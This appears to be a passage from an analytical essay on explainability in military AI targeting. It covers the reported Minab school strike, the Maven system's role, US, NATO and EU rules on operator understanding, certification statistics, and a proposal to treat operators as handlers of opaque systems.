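On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Free Press Journal put the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

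The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances divided it from the military area by about 2017, and images from the following year showed bright paint and a football field. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. That database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, continued to list a Revolutionary Guards facility there. The Decoder, summarising Los Angeles Times reporting, says the database's automated replacement is years behind schedule.

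Targeting officials reportedly used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019 would have been taken after the walls and the football field appeared. Either the images were older than reported and therefore out of date, or the school was visible and people failed to recognise it.

The site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. According to The Free Press Journal, a Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated its software was the cause.

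CNN's sources described a different failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) specifies that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

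The published accounts do not show whether the alerts appeared in Maven or who saw them. Some staff may have been waiting for a warning from Maven while their superiors ignored warnings elsewhere. Or everyone may have been able to see the alerts, in which case the staff had less excuse.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also removed a possible check by cutting the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist from these teams reviewed the site, although the rules did not require it. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken one person 167 hours, or ten people about 17 hours each.

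Each of these failures needed a different remedy, and reasons for the target label would have helped with only some of them.

| Reported failure | Main cause | Would an explanation have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed a military site | Old data | Yes, if it showed when someone had last verified the entry |
| The 2019 note never reached the database | Unconnected systems | No, because the note was out of reach |
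| Staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence | Misunderstanding of the system | Yes, if it stated what Maven did not check |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Haste and human judgement | Probably not, because they already had the warnings |
| No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Staffing policy | No |

Opacity most plausibly contributed through the misunderstanding about Maven, which could have arisen without an uninterpretable neural network. Staff needed to be told plainly that the software took the database's classification as given, much as the Patriot crew needed to know how broad their system's criteria were. An attribution that read "listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility" would have accurately described the basis for the identification, but it would probably have made staff more confident.

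Several people have objected to blaming AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and argued that software comparing old and new satellite pictures, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Bloomberg's later account gives Maven a larger role, but both accounts could be true, because software can pass on a person's error and other people can fail to catch it. In NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision with AI's help. That was his opinion, and a person making the decision could still have relied too heavily on AI.

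The investigators examined databases, messages and computer logs, so they may know what the staff saw on their screens. They submitted a report to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. CNN's other sources said that Central Command had locked the material away. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted that the inquiry was still unpublished in late October and AI's role unresolved. The public lacks an explanation because of secrecy, and the Pentagon could provide much of it by releasing the report.

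### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a person familiar with the matter who said these functions had already identified some anomalies. No public figures exist for how many of those anomalies were real or how many others the functions missed.

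Even a fairly poor check of this kind could be useful, because a false alarm only creates extra work. If five of 1,000 listed sites were outdated, and the software flagged 80% of those and 5% of the others, it would flag four outdated sites and about 50 up-to-date ones. Only 7% of the flags would be right, but a specialist who needed ten minutes to compare each site with recent pictures could check all 54 in nine hours, instead of 167 hours for the whole list.

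An operator would not need to know how the software found the inconsistency, because they could see a new wall or a football field in a recent photograph. In this example, the software would still miss one outdated site, and a commander in a hurry could bypass its warnings about the other four.

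## What operators are required to understand, and the dispute over explanation, 2012 to 2026

Most American, NATO and EU rules require people to understand a threat-identification system in general, though several leave open who those people are. None clearly requires the system to give its operator a reason for each output. Critics argue that a commander cannot lawfully act on a label without knowing the reasons for it. Others reply that soldiers have always relied on partners whose reasoning they cannot inspect, including dogs and other people.

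### American rules, 2012 to 2023

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2012), the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, required an interface that was "readily understandable to trained operators", gave "traceable feedback on system status" and had clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A console that showed only "hostile, 0.95", with no reason for the identification, could have met all of these requirements.

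The current wording, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds an example of an understandable interface, one that makes clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. This information doesn't explain why a track received its label.

The 2023 revision also requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In an annotated copy published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre, its director of studies, noted that this clause was new and connected it with the rise of deep learning. The clause does not define "relevant personnel" or require them to be on shift. An engineer who could describe the training data and the usual errors might satisfy it, even if nobody could explain why the system had labelled a particular aircraft hostile.

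The directive covers only weapon systems, including those in which a person selects the target, and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It therefore applies to a Patriot battery but not to a network-intrusion detector. It probably also excludes software that only recommends targets to a person, unless the software is part of a weapon.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive waives this for operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These systems give an operator the least time to question a label, but they must still meet the requirements for testing and interfaces.

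In February 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted a broader set of rules, five ethical principles for the department's AI. The traceability principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", how it was developed and how it operates. The methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. This principle again concerns the system as a whole. In 2023, the directive still required officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for the five principles.

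Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new directive revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it, and called the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

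According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum also orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products. A supplier that considers its model unreliable for some task could still warn the military, but it would risk losing its contract if it tried to forbid that use.

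The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, changing the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. Bloomberg saw the unpublished text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes people initiating actions in current practice and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

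An unexplained label would matter more if the military adopted systems that initiate actions, because an operator who only monitors needs a reason to intervene, and the label alone does not provide one. When a strike requires the operator's approval, the operator can withhold it for lack of a reason.

### NATO and the European Union

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability". Members commit to applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review and validation. The principle does not specify whether the operator, the commander or a technical reviewer must understand them.

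Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", information relevant to explaining the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An operator can comply with that rule without knowing how the system found the match.

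The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it could cover a police force's face-matching system but not an army's. For civilian systems, the high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | A reason for each output? |
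|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Trained operators | The interface and system status | No |
| US traceability principle, 2020 | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, its development and its operation | No |
| US directive, 2023 | Operators, and "relevant personnel" | The interface, and the technology and data sources | No |
| NATO principle, 2021 | Not specified | The application, "appropriately" | Not specified |
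| EU Articles 13 and 14 | Users and overseers | Capacities, limits and how to interpret outputs | Only "where applicable" |

Article 86 of the same Act comes closer to requiring reasons for a particular case. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI system's role in those decisions. They receive the explanation after the decision is made, so it would not help an operator make the decision.

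### Certifying a system without an audit trail

Before a force uses a weapon, testers have to certify that it meets its requirements. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2020 that these testers have no audit trail when an AI system cannot explain its outputs.

With handwritten rules, a tester can trace an output to the rule that produced it and look for other cases that would trigger the same rule. A tester who read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile could have looked for friendly aircraft that would also meet them, without a flight test. A tester can't do this by reading a neural network's weights, and has to run cases through the network and count the errors.

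Counting errors becomes expensive when the errors are rare. If a system makes a dangerous mistake with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough error-free tests to push that chance down to 5%:

n ≈ 3 / p

In 2003 Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. Showing that a new system does better would take about 60,000 test flights with no such error. Simulated flights are cheaper, but they contain only the situations someone thought to simulate. The result also applies only to the version tested. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

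An explanation can suggest which tests to run, although it does not reduce the number needed for that statistical claim. If a faithful explanation shows that a classifier responds to desert, a tester can try it on launchers in a forest. Explanations are therefore useful in certification even when operators have no time to read them.

### Secrecy on top of technical opacity

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes national-security AI as a black box inside another one. She explains that classification already makes it hard for Congress and the courts to check whether the executive is acting lawfully. When officials also rely on an AI system they cannot understand, they may be unable to fully explain their decision even to someone cleared to hear it.

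Secrecy and technical opacity make each other worse because each blocks a common remedy for the other. Outside researchers can study a technically opaque civilian system by feeding it cases or comparing its results with a simpler model, as they did with the COMPAS risk score, but they cannot do this with a classified system. An inspector with a clearance can examine the classified model but may find only millions of weights, which don't explain its outputs.

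Deeks expects this to make several existing problems harder, including judging whether an action was lawful and deciding who was at fault. She suggests that Congress regulate high-risk uses through a law modelled on the covert action statute, or at least require regular reports. She also wants government lawyers involved early, when officials choose a system's data and settings. These measures would help mainly with secrecy. Officials can tell Congress what a system is for, how its makers tested it and how often it was wrong, but they can't explain why it chose a particular target if nobody knows.

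According to NDTV, the 2026 targeting doctrine is unclassified but still withheld from the public, who can get only the 2018 edition.

### The case for requiring reasons

Under the law of war, commanders must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Critics of opaque systems argue that a commander cannot make these judgements from a label, because a label contains no evidence to weigh. They add that a commander who is questioned about a strike must be able to justify it with more than the software's recommendation.

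This argument is strongest when the label is the only evidence. Suppose software infers from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group, and nobody has seen him with a weapon. The facts behind that inference are then the whole case against him, and a commander who does not know them has no evidence to assess.

The case for requiring an explanation is weaker when other evidence exists. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A staff member looks at the video, sees no weapon and dismisses the flag without learning why the software raised it. Similarly, a clear picture of a missile launcher may justify a strike regardless of why the software flagged it. In both cases the person needs reasons to believe something about the target, which may differ from the reasons for the network's output.

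### People as handlers

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, criticised military uses of explainable AI in 2024. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), he proposes that people who work with opaque systems should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A handler cannot see why a dog does something, but has trained with it and knows when it is likely to misbehave.

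Wood argues that trust does not require transparency, drawing on research that divides trust into judgements about whether someone is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. An opaque system that passes tests in many conditions can be capable and reliable, and one that holds back when civilians are near might count as ethical. People trust one another in all these ways without seeing into each other's minds. He also argues that explanations help only people who already trust them, and that they can create a false sense of security. The 2003 soldier-detection experiments support the claim about false security.

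Wood's proposal asks much more of an army than ordinary instruction does. Handlers would join a system during its training, learn what data it uses and try to trick or break it. In the field they could refuse to use it, and they would answer for what it did. Afterwards they would help technicians find the cause of any failure and have a say in retraining. Wood is only partly against explanations, because he thinks they can help people who know a system this well.

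He also lists ways the comparison with dogs fails. A fault in one AI system can spread to every platform that runs it, while a dog's fright affects only that dog. Software fails because of bad data or electronic interference, and handlers would have to learn different warning signs. Wood notes that even pet owners, who can sense when their animal is unwell or upset, are not always better at predicting what it will do.

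Wood and Rebera argue that commanders should by default not use opaque systems, and that a commander who lacks a minimum understanding of such a system should not use it at all. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can use up. They would therefore let a commander facing attacks on several fronts hand some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise start making poor decisions and no colleague or more predictable system could take them on.

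An operator would rely on the system most when she had the least attention left for checking it. One proposed answer is to set limits in advance, for example by letting the system act alone only against incoming missiles and drones. Such limits reduce the danger, but in 2003 Patriot had similarly narrow permission to fire at missiles in self-defence, and a descending Tornado jet met its criteria.

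No experiment has tested any of this. Wood calls his account a sketch and says only research on real teams can show how much explanations help or mislead handlers.

### People can be questioned

One reply to the comparison with human subordinates is that a commander can question them. If a lookout reports a hostile aircraft, the commander can ask what he saw, how sure he is and what else it might be. An inquiry can hold the lookout responsible for a false or careless answer.

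People's accounts are not always accurate, as the *Vincennes* crew's memories of a descending aircraft show, but an account can be useful without perfectly recording someone's thinking. The lookout's answer gives the commander something to check, and the lookout has a reason to be careful because he may have to defend it. A language model can answer the same questions, but it has no career to lose, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the label.

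Dogs cannot be questioned either, so this reply does not rebut the half of Wood's comparison that concerns them. Armies give dogs narrow tasks, which do not include judging whether a building is a lawful target, and hold the handler responsible for the result. A system that identifies targets does work closer to that of an intelligence officer, whom a commander would expect to give reasons.

Making the handler responsible settles whom to ask after a mistake, but it is fair only if the handler could have foreseen the mistake or refused to take the risk. This is why Wood's demand for early involvement matters. That demand is realistic for a robot with a small crew, but it is hard to see how it could work for the Maven Smart System, which has thousands of users. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that objections to one type of military AI may not apply to another.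 Likewise, the handler proposal may suit some systems and not others.

### A situation nobody tested

Suppose an army tests an image classifier in a dry region, where every truck carrying a long tube is a missile launcher. It then uses the classifier in a flooded valley, where relief crews carry drainage pipes on similar trucks. The classifier labels one of the relief trucks "launcher, 0.95".

The reliability measured in testing no longer applies. Suppose the classifier performed in testing as in the earlier radar example, where 10 of 1,000 objects were hostile and 16% of flags were right. If the pipes cause it to flag 40% of harmless vehicles instead of 5%, it will produce 396 false flags for every 9.5 true ones, and only about 2.3% of its flags will be right. An operator who trusts the test result will overestimate the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher roughly sevenfold.

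A good handler could avoid this mistake without any explanation. Wood expects handlers to know that they cannot be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, and a flood is easy to notice. A different camera setting or a new type of decoy is not. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who warn that operators may have little awareness of when a system has gone beyond the conditions it was designed for. A dog may hesitate in strange surroundings, but the classifier can keep displaying 0.95, and a handler who developed his instincts in the desert may feel no unease.

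Requiring a reason might not protect the relief crew either. A heatmap would highlight the pipe, and a written reason might be "long tube on a truck". Both would be accurate and could make the operator more confident. Showing the operator the most similar training pictures would be more useful. They would all show launchers in dry country, and an operator who noticed that none showed a pipe or a flood would have reason to doubt the identification.

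A human spotter could make the same error, but the commander could ask him what else the truck might be carrying, and someone who knew about the flood might think of drainage pipes. The answer helps only if the commander acts on it. The captain of the *Vincennes* fired even though an officer had suggested that the aircraft was commercial.

Both sides of the dispute would probably tell the commander not to strike on this label alone. A drone could take a closer look, or an officer could call the relief agency. If the truck were a launcher preparing to fire, people could die because of the delay, and an air-defence crew with one minute might have no time for either check. In that case, only earlier decisions about where the system may be used and what it may do without confirmation could still protect people. A rule against acting on the classifier's labels outside the terrain where the army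 had tested it would have covered the flooded valley, if the operator knew which terrain that was.
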